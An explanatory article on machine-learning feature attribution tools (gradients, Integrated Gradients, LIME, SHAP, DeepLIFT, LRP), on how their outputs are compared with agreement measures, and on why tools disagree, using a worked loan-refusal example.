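# Checking AI explanations across tools and under adversarial tests

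## What explanation tools compute and how their outputs are compared

An explanation tool is a program that takes a machine learning model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model gave that output. The most common kind of account is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to that output, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. People use these tools in medicine, finance, law and science, on models too complicated to interpret directly. Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing attributions over the past decade, and two methods often give different numbers for the same output.

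In an invented example, a bank's model uses four facts about a loan applicant (her income, debt, age and years in her job) to compute an approval score. The score falls below the bank's cutoff, so the bank refuses her the loan. An analyst then runs two explanation tools on that score.

| Feature | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 |
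| Job | +0.05 | −0.2 |

According to tool A, only her debt counted against her, and her job helped slightly. According to tool B, her job is the second reason for the refusal. So whether the bank's letter mentions her job depends on which tool the analyst used. The table doesn't show which tool is right, and both could be, because the two columns may measure different things.

### What the numbers are

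The model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, here the approval score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of $n$ contributions to $f(x)$ relative to a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of what the features contribute. They reason that people who blame a cause for an outcome are already comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline. Loans have no obvious baseline, since an applicant with zero income, the average applicant and the last applicant the bank approved are all defensible choices. Some methods need an explicit baseline and some don't, as the formulas show.

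The simplest attribution is the **gradient**,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the score would change if feature $i$ changed a little and everything else stayed put. Its units are awkward. The gradient for income is in score per dollar and the gradient for age in score per year, so ranking one above the other means little until someone has put the features on a common scale. **Gradient times input**,

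$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

gets rid of the units. In a linear model it is the coefficient times the feature's value, which practitioners have long inspected when they debug such models.

Both methods have a serious flaw in that they can give no credit to a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature no credit, although it is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a model's score stops rising with income above some level, a rich applicant's gradient for income is zero even though income got her most of her score.

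**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The formula averages the gradient for feature $i$ as every feature moves from its baseline value to its real value at the same relative pace, then multiplies that average by the total change in feature $i$. In the example above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its contribution is 1, which is the full change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the contributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*.

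SmoothGrad also uses the gradient, but averages it over many copies of the input with random noise added to each. It does this because the gradient in deep networks can fluctuate much faster than the output. All of these methods are *gradient-based*, meaning they need access to the model's derivatives.

*Perturbation-based* methods need only the ability to run the model. They change the input and record how the output changes. **LIME** does this by fitting a simple stand-in for the model in the neighbourhood of one input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as the search for a simple model $g$ that minimises

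$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Each $z$ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which features keep their real values, and $x_z$ is the input with the remaining features altered. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for altered inputs that are closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity in $g$. Usually $g$ is linear, and its coefficients are the attribution. For the refused applicant, LIME would generate a few thousand variations on her application, score them with the bank's model, and fit a weighted linear model to the scores.

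The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. If the features are added one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders. Shapley proved that, for a given $v$, no other division satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and if $v$ is the sum of two functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those functions.

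Calculating Shapley values raises two practical problems. First, most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is "absent", and this choice can change the result. Second, the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Four features have only 16 subsets, but Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. SHAP, the best-known family of tools for calculating Shapley values, therefore mostly estimates them. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear model to the results much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that a fit over all the subsets would reproduce the Shapley values exactly. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees and needs no sampling.

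Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can assign credit differently even when they share a baseline and their attributions add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it alone determines the output, and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, $(1/2, 1/2)$, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Neither a bug nor sampling noise causes the difference, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who otherwise argue for Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

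Two more methods work backward through the network's layers. **DeepLIFT** compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference in output back through the layers, using ratios of differences where ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives. Its contributions, like those of Integrated Gradients, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. **Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) redistributes the output score layer by layer down to the input features, using a propagation rule that the analyst chooses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this procedure to current in an electrical circuit, because all the relevance that flows into a neuron flows out to the neurons below it.

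### Model, method, library, setting

When two explanations of "the same" decision differ, there are four places to look for the cause, and people often run them together.

The *model* may differ. When a bank retrains its scoring network, the explanation may change along with the network. But two networks can have different weights and still give identical outputs on every input, and training can end at either one depending on where it started. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that such networks should get identical attributions, which they call implementation invariance. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule of calculus gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. They say DeepLIFT and LRP fail it because these methods replace derivatives with finite differences, which don't chain together in the same way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated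 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also says that DeepLIFT and LRP fail, and it counts SHAP among the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey say that whether DeepLIFT and LRP meet the requirement depends on the propagation rule and the architecture. These positions are compatible if the claim that the two methods fail is about the methods in general. With a tool that fails the requirement, the stated reasons for the applicant's refusal could change even if the model's decisions about every possible applicant stayed the same.

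The *method* is the mathematical procedure, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients. The same method name can refer to different formulas. Samek and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey write it with absolute values and note that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model. An analyst who takes absolute values can't tell whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant.

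The *library* is the software package that implements the method. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes one from Facebook AI for models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The library offers many gradient-based and perturbation-based methods through a single interface, so switching from Integrated Gradients to DeepLIFT means changing only a line or two of code. Other packages are more specialised. The SHAP library, which has the same name as the method, concentrates on Shapley values, and Zennit concentrates on LRP and related methods. To turn an equation into code, a library's developers have to decide how to handle layers that the equation doesn't mention, or how to approximate an integral. Sarpong and Commey warn that their table of which methods have which mathematical properties describes the standard formulations, and that software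 may differ.

The *setting* means the conditions under which someone made the explanation: library and version, baseline, sampling, random seed, data and purpose. The library deserves separate attention because two packages can differ even when everything else is equal. Analysts still have to make these choices when they use a unified interface. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that the quality of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the SHAP variants and several other methods depends on a baseline that the user must choose carefully.

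Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at a finite number of points along the line, and the number of points varies widely. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough. For their comparison of methods, Samek and colleagues took five steps from each of five random starting points near zero, 25 evaluations in all. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used 2,990 steps when they timed their library on an image model. These counts served different purposes, and they don't show that the resulting attributions would differ much. But a reader can't tell from a chart labeled only "Integrated Gradients" which procedure produced it. Completeness provides a partial check, since contributions that add up to well short of $f(x) - f(x')$ are a sign of too few steps.

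Sarpong and Commey give an example of a full description of the setting, filled in for a credit-risk model. The model is an ensemble of decision trees, and the output being explained is the probability of default. The features are 14 columns of a table, and the comparison set is 1,000 records from the training data. The method is TreeSHAP, calculated exactly, with absent features filled in from the comparison set. Sarpong and Commey also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method credits them. Any of these items could have been different. For example, an attribution for the probability of default has the opposite signs from an attribution for the probability of repayment, so two analysts who don't check which output the other used can report opposite signs without disagreeing about anything.

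An *observer* is any person, organization or model that produces, scores or reads an explanation. Observers include the analyst at the bank, the bank itself when it writes to the applicant, an auditor who checks the letter and, in some recent work, a second model that acts as judge. Observers choose the settings and what counts as agreement.

### Six ways to score agreement

Practitioners don't trust comparisons made by subtracting one tool's scores from another's. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 24 said that the raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted line and SHAP returns shares of a total, so there's no reason a 0.3 from LIME should equal a 0.3 from SHAP.

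The interviewees made coarser comparisons. For 21 of them, the critical information was which features ranked highest, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen cared about the direction of each feature's contribution. One of them described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. The order of the top features mattered to 18, and 16 checked the order of particular features they had in mind, such as whether salary ranked above credit score.

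Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six *agreement measures*, with which they went on to find frequent disagreement between popular methods. Four of the measures look only at the top $k$ features, where "top" means largest in magnitude, whatever the sign. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, *feature agreement* is the share they have in common:

$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}.$$

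*Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. *Rank agreement* counts it only if it has the same position in both, and *signed rank agreement* requires both the same sign and the same position. The other two measures work on any set of features the user selects. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

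For the refused applicant, tool A's order by magnitude is income, debt, age, job, and tool B's is debt, income, job, age. With $k = 3$ for the first four measures and all four features for the other two, the scores are:

| Measure | What matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | income and debt are in both top threes | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | income is positive and debt negative in both | 2/3 |
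| Rank agreement | no shared feature has the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | no shared feature has the same position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | every feature is off by one place | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | all pairs except income–debt and age–job | 4/6 |

The usual formula for rank correlation is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / \bigl(n(n^2-1)\bigr)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of feature $i$. Here it gives $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

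The 2/3 could be quoted as evidence that the tools agree, and the zeros as evidence that they don't. However, 2/3 is the lowest feature agreement possible here, because two sets of three features drawn from four must share at least two. Two random rankings would average 3/4. Feature agreement also depends heavily on $k$. It is 0 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$, 2/3 for $k = 3$ and 1 again for $k = 4$. Chance agreement can also be high on real data. For example, Krishna and colleagues score a seven-feature dataset on criminal defendants at $k = 5$, where two random rankings would share about 71% of their top features on average.

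The rank correlation between the two tools depends on how the features are ranked and which ones are included. Ranking all four features by magnitude gives 0.6. Ranking them by signed value, from most helpful to most harmful, gives 1, because both tools produce the order income, age, job, debt. Ranking only income and debt by magnitude gives −1, because the tools put those two in opposite orders.

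The job is the only feature on which the tools would lead to different letters. Tool A gives it +0.05 and tool B gives it −0.2, but it isn't in tool A's top three, so sign agreement at $k = 3$ doesn't compare the two signs. At $k = 4$ it does, and the score is 3/4. The measures also ignore the sum of each tool's values, which is +0.35 for tool A and −0.20 for tool B. If both methods had the completeness property and the analyst had used the same output and baseline, these sums would match. They don't, so either the output or baseline differed, or at least one method lacks that property.

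The six scores compare one explanation with another. None measures *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, so two tools could score 1 on all six and both be wrong. Faithfulness is harder to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the side effects of altering the data.

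There are four views on when an explanation deserves belief. Some people believe an explanation when independent tools agree on it. Others reply that neither agreement nor disagreement means much until someone has shown that the tools measure the same thing. A third group would believe a tool once it has passed tests in which the tester knew the right answer in advance. A fourth would withhold belief until the maker of an explanation has disclosed their identity and the settings they used.

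## The case for trusting what several tools agree on

In the loan example, tools A and B disagree about the applicant's job, but both show her debt counting against her. An analyst who can't check either tool directly will probably trust the result about debt more than the one about her job. Each tool can be wrong, but if they go wrong for different reasons, they are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same feature, so a result they agree on is less likely to be an artefact of one tool.

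Checking whether tools agree is also appealing because there is no better check, and it seems to require only a second tool. Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

Patrick Hall, Navdeep Gill and Lingyao Meng, who developed interpretability software at the company H2O.ai, recommended this kind of cross-checking in July 2018. In O'Reilly's *Testing machine learning explanation techniques*, they told practitioners to test their explanation tools, use more than one type and look for consistent results. They had two reasons for thinking that nearly all explanations are approximate. First, models combine and recombine their input variables, while a lender has to explain a refusal one original variable at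 a time. Second, training on the same data can produce many accurate models that weigh the inputs differently, so very similar predictions can have different explanations. (Running more tools on one model doesn't help with the second problem, and they also recommended comparing several models.)

Their best example uses simulated data. They trained a model made of decision trees on data in which the target depended on only four variables, through the formula

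$$num1 \cdot num4 + |num8| \cdot num9^2 + e,$$

where $e$ is a small random error. Three tools ranked the variables slightly differently overall, but all of them put these four ahead of the rest. For one record near the median prediction, however, LIME, SHAP and treeinterpreter (a package that follows a record's path through the trees) all flagged *num2*, which had nothing to do with the target. Had only one tool flagged it, Hall, Gill and Meng would have doubted the tool. Since all three did, they concluded that the model had probably learned to use *num2* by mistake.

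This is a good case for agreement, because the formula shows what generated the data and not what the model learned. An analyst who graded the tools against the formula alone would have marked all three wrong. But Hall, Gill and Meng report no direct check of their conclusion, such as scrambling *num2* and seeing how the model's predictions change. They also accepted the tools' agreement as evidence but discounted a disagreement. LIME gave every important variable a negative weight while the other two tools gave a mixture of signs, which they attributed to LIME starting from an intercept of 0.7 for a prediction of 0.3. That explanation is reasonable, but an analyst who counts every agreement as evidence and explains away every disagreement will trust her tools whatever they return.

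Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, trace the idea of trusting results that several methods agree on to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model in population biology simplifies nature in some false way. If models with different false assumptions all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis. Weisberg developed it for theoretical models, while Staley and Karaca asked whether experimental results survive a change of apparatus or procedure.

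### How much a second tool adds

Suppose a tool flags a truly important feature with probability 0.8 and an unimportant one with probability 0.2. Before running it, the analyst thinks the feature is as likely to be important as not. If the tool flags the feature, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is important:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Now a second tool with the same error rates flags it too. If the two tools err independently, both will flag an important feature with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and an unimportant one with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the answer rises to

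$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.04} \approx 0.94.$$

But if the second tool makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags the feature whenever the first one does, and the probability stays at 0.8. If the second tool copies the first tool half the time and gives an independent result the other half, the probability is about 0.86, so the copying removes more than half of the gain.

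Independence here means that, once we know whether the feature is important, knowing one tool's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. The analyst can't judge independence by how often the tools agree, because two tools will agree often if both are accurate or if they share a flaw.

The starting probability also matters. If only one in ten of a model's features is important, two independent flags raise the probability that a feature is important to just 0.64. The 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, and learning the real rates requires testing the tools on cases where the answer is known.

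### Tools that share machinery

Attribution methods have very different origins. Shapley values come from game theory, Integrated Gradients from calculus and LIME from curve fitting, so they look like independent witnesses. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods have a common structure. Each one approximates the model $f$ near the input $x_0$ with a linear model $g$, chosen to minimise an average error:

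$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The random noise $\xi$ turns $x_0$ into altered inputs, its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which altered inputs count, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on them. The eight methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$.

| How the input varies | Methods | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
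| Random noise added to the features | C-LIME | The model's output |
| Random noise added to the features | SmoothGrad, and the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing | The model's gradient |
| The whole input scaled down towards zero | Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input as the scaling shrinks to nothing | The model's gradient |
| Features switched on or off | LIME, KernelSHAP, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time | The model's output |

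Methods that vary the input in the same way are weak checks on each other. LIME and KernelSHAP, for instance, differ mainly in how they weight the altered inputs (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, 2020). An analyst who fills in switched-off features with unrealistic values can get misleading explanations from both.

Some methods in different rows are also related. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes LIME as an approximation of the gradient, which relates it to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

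In one case the overlap is total. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. SmoothGrad averages gradients, while C-LIME never looks at a gradient and fits a line to the model's outputs. If both draw their altered inputs $a$ from the same normal distribution around $x$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their expected explanations are identical:

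$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

When the noise is independent across features, each feature's score is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. So, given enough samples, a gradient-based tool and a perturbation-based tool will agree whatever the model is and whether or not the explanation is good. Their agreement can still show that neither program has a bug and that both used enough samples. The result doesn't apply to LIME as usually installed, which first converts continuous features into categories.

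Tools that aren't identical can also share an error. The earlier function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, the gradient and gradient times input give the feature a score at or near zero, as do SmoothGrad and C-LIME with narrow noise. If the question is what raised the output from its baseline, all four are wrong. Integrated Gradients gives the feature full credit, but a majority vote would reject its answer four to one. A developer who builds a model to mislead one of these methods may well mislead related ones too.

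Han and colleagues list several methods that don't fit their framework, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers. Agreement between one of these and one of the eight that do fit may be better evidence than agreement among the eight, but the two methods aren't necessarily independent. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, for example, both measure contributions relative to a reference input, so a badly chosen reference would distort both.

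Pairing an explanation tool with a different kind of evidence is more promising. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, watched eight practitioners spend about half an hour each looking for faults in a language model. They used a toolkit Beekman had built, which included SHAP, Integrated Gradients, a version of LRP, benchmark tests and 17 metrics. All eight cross-checked samples, metrics and interpretability results before drawing conclusions. One combined SHAP results with a set of language tests and their own reading of the outputs, and concluded that the model was bad at semantics. Reading an output and computing Shapley values are likely to fail for different reasons, so combining them is closer to what the calculation requires than combining SHAP and LIME.

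This study looked at habits, though, and Beekman didn't plant a fault for the participants to find, so nobody knows whether cross-checking led them to the right diagnosis. They mostly compared runs of a model with different prompts or parameters, rather than comparing explanation tools. Six of the eight also needed outside help, such as from a chatbot, to understand unfamiliar methods or metrics.

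### Agreement with conditions attached

Schuster and Boge accept that agreement alone isn't enough and try to say what else an analyst should ask for. Their main criterion, *explanatory robustness*, has two parts. The first is that methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same case:

$$d\bigl(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ is an input together with the model's output, $X$ and $\hat{X}$ are the explanations from two methods, and $\phi$ converts $\hat{X}$ into a form comparable with $X$, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The distance $d$ between $X$ and the converted $\hat{X}$ must be below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which depends on the context. The "same goal" condition rules out comparisons such as a SHAP account of a whole model with a LIME account of one decision.

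The second part is that the methods give different explanations of clearly different cases. Two tools that named income as the main reason for every decision would always agree, but their agreement would be useless. In the calculation above, they would flag income with probability 1 whether or not it mattered, so the analyst's probability would not change. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since a bank can refuse two very different applicants for the same reason.

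Schuster and Boge also require each method to be robust before anyone compares it with others, meaning that it explains similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Popular methods fail this requirement. In some experiments they cite, several kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for a trained network and for an untrained one with random weights. In others, adding a constant to the input changed the heatmap but not the network's prediction.

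These conditions catch tools that agree because they ignore the model, but not tools that agree because they share a method. Schuster and Boge say that the methods should be prone to different kinds of error, but their formulas don't measure this. SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass the first condition for every model, by the theorem above. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, for models with bounded gradients, both explanations change only gradually as the input changes, so the pair does well on similar inputs too. An analyst would have to establish the methods' independence separately, by looking at how they work.

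Schuster and Boge present no experiments and say that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria is a bad sign. Schuster and Boge leave it to future benchmarks with known correct explanations to measure how strongly passing the criteria correlates with correctness.

### Training a model so that its tools agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, took a different approach and changed the model. Training a network means adjusting it to minimise a loss, normally a penalty for wrong predictions. They added a term that lowers the loss when two explanations, $E_1$ and $E_2$, agree:

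$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr].$$

(The published formula has a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, but the correlations need a minus sign for minimising the loss to increase agreement.) The first term is the usual penalty. In the second, $p$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. The loss includes both because two explanations can have nearly identical scores and still rank the features differently. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations.

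They chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients as $E_1$ and $E_2$ because standard training needs differentiable explanations. They trained small networks on three datasets with six or seven features each. On unseen California housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was in the loss. Random rankings would agree on half of all pairs, so 56% was barely better than chance. The gain in agreement between the other methods is less surprising given that Han and colleagues place all four in the same family.

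The cost in accuracy was small at this setting (with $\mu = 0.75$):

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues treat the linear model's accuracy as the minimum acceptable, because anyone willing to accept less could use the linear model and read its coefficients. In one of their settings, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only the ordinary correlation in the loss, accuracy on the housing data fell below that minimum, to 80.3%.

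One objection is that this agreement may no longer be evidence that the explanations are good. Agreement between independent tools is informative because they are unlikely to agree by accident. After this training, they agree because the network was optimised to make them agree, and they might do so even if both explanations were bad. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the network learns to make the tools return matching but uninformative scores.

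To test this, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones, and counted how often a tool's top five included at least one of them. If training for agreement had corrupted the explanations, this should have happened more often after training. It fell from 11.8% of cases to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on the bank data. A random ranking would put at least one random feature in the top five over 98% of the time. They conclude that training for agreement doesn't corrupt the explanations.

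The full results are more mixed. Across three datasets and six methods, the rate of crediting random features fell in twelve combinations, rose in five and stayed the same in one. All five rises were on the housing data, which also supplied the headline gain in agreement. SHAP's rate there more than doubled, from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test is also narrow, because two tools could both ignore the random features and still share a wrong ranking of the real ones.

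A more charitable explanation for the gain is that training made the model itself easier to explain. In a region where a model is exactly linear, there is only one slope to find, so the tools are likely to agree on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks did become more nearly linear. But when they used weight decay, which penalises large weights, to make networks more linear, agreement hardly improved, so linearity can't fully explain the gain.

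The retrained network is a different model. If the bank retrained its scoring network this way, tools A and B might agree about the next applicant's job, but the bank still wouldn't know which tool had been right about the first applicant. Schwarzschild and colleagues make the more modest claim that when tools agree, the choice between them matters less to the people affected. The next applicant would at least get the same letter whichever tool the analyst used.

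## The case that disagreeing tools answer different questions

Cross-checking assumes that the tools measure the same quantity. Suppose tool A measures how the applicant's score would change if she had spent a little longer in her job, and tool B measures how much her time in the job affects her score compared with a typical approved applicant's. Then A's +0.05 and B's −0.2 can both be right, because more time in the job would raise her score slightly, and she has less of it than a typical approved applicant.

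This can happen even in a model with only two features. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 for the input $(2, 3)$.

The gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (3, 2)$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 gives $2.1 \times 3 = 6.3$, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 gives $2 \times 3.1 = 6.2$.

For Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and the gradient there is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The contributions are

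$$2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3.$$

Calculating the Shapley value requires the output for each subset of features, with absent features set to their baseline values. With baseline $(0, 0)$, the output is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added second gets credit for the 6, so each feature averages 3 over the two possible orders.

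Now change the baseline to $(1, 1)$. The point on the line is $(1 + \alpha, 1 + 2\alpha)$, the gradient there is $(1 + 2\alpha, 1 + \alpha)$, and Integrated Gradients gives

$$1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2, \qquad 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 3.$$

The Shapley value uses four outputs: $f(1,1) = 1$, $f(2,1) = 2$, $f(1,3) = 3$ and $f(2,3) = 6$. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second raises it by 3, an average of 2. For $x_2$, the increases are 2 and 4, an average of 3.

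| Method | Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | $x_2$ |

All the arithmetic is right. The gradient describes the effect of a small change from the current input. The last row divides up the rise from 1 to 6, and $x_2$ gets more of it because it moved further from the baseline.

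The choice of baseline can also reduce a feature's contribution to zero. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at the input $(1, 1)$, where Integrated Gradients gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with baseline $(1, 0)$. In the second case $x_1$ gets zero because it already equals its baseline value. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has the same income, her income will also get zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

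### What happens when the baselines match

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that mismatches like these explain most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. Koenen and Wright sort methods for neural networks into four groups by what their scores measure.

| Group | Methods | What a score measures |
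|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | How fast the output changes with the feature |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, LRP | Contribution relative to a built-in baseline, often zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a baseline the analyst picks |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Contribution relative to many baselines drawn from the data |

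(DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT results over its baselines, and expected gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients.)

To show the difference, they trained a network on data from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

in which $X_2$ has an average of 2. The gradient gave $X_2$ a score close to 1 for every record, because that is its coefficient. Gradient times input gave it about 2 on average, and Integrated Gradients with the average record as baseline gave it about 0 on average. A reader who looked only at the size of the scores could conclude that $X_2$ was important or that it hardly mattered.

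Their main simulations used formulas of the same additive kind, in which each feature has its own separate effect, so they knew the true effect of every feature on every record. They trained networks on 12 features, repeated each setup 200 times, and correlated each method's scores for a feature with that feature's true effects across 1,000 test records. On data that wasn't centred on zero, methods with a zero baseline did worse as the effects became more complicated. Using each feature's average as the baseline fixed this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. These two methods then hardly differed from the Shapley-based ones, and all correlated strongly with the true effects. The gradient and SmoothGrad still did badly, as expected, because they don't measure contributions. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

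That conclusion holds for the scores but not for the rankings. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation. But these shifts can change which feature ranks first, which matters to a bank that has to name the top reasons for a refusal. Koenen and Wright ran another simulation in which only 10 of 20 features mattered, and checked whether each method ranked those 10 highest. The gradient, which had failed the first test, was almost perfect when the effects were linear. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the average as baseline did clearly worse than the Shapley-based methods, although the two groups had performed almost equally before.

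One possible reason is that their baselines still didn't quite match. In the formula above, $X_3$ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, so its average is 0.5. The square of that average is 0.25, but the average of $X_3^2$ is 1. For a record with $X_3 = 1$, a network that had learned the formula exactly would give $X_3$ a contribution of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ relative to the average record, and $1 - 1 = 0$ relative to the whole dataset. These are different baselines, but an analyst could easily mistake "compared with the average applicant" for "compared with applicants on average".

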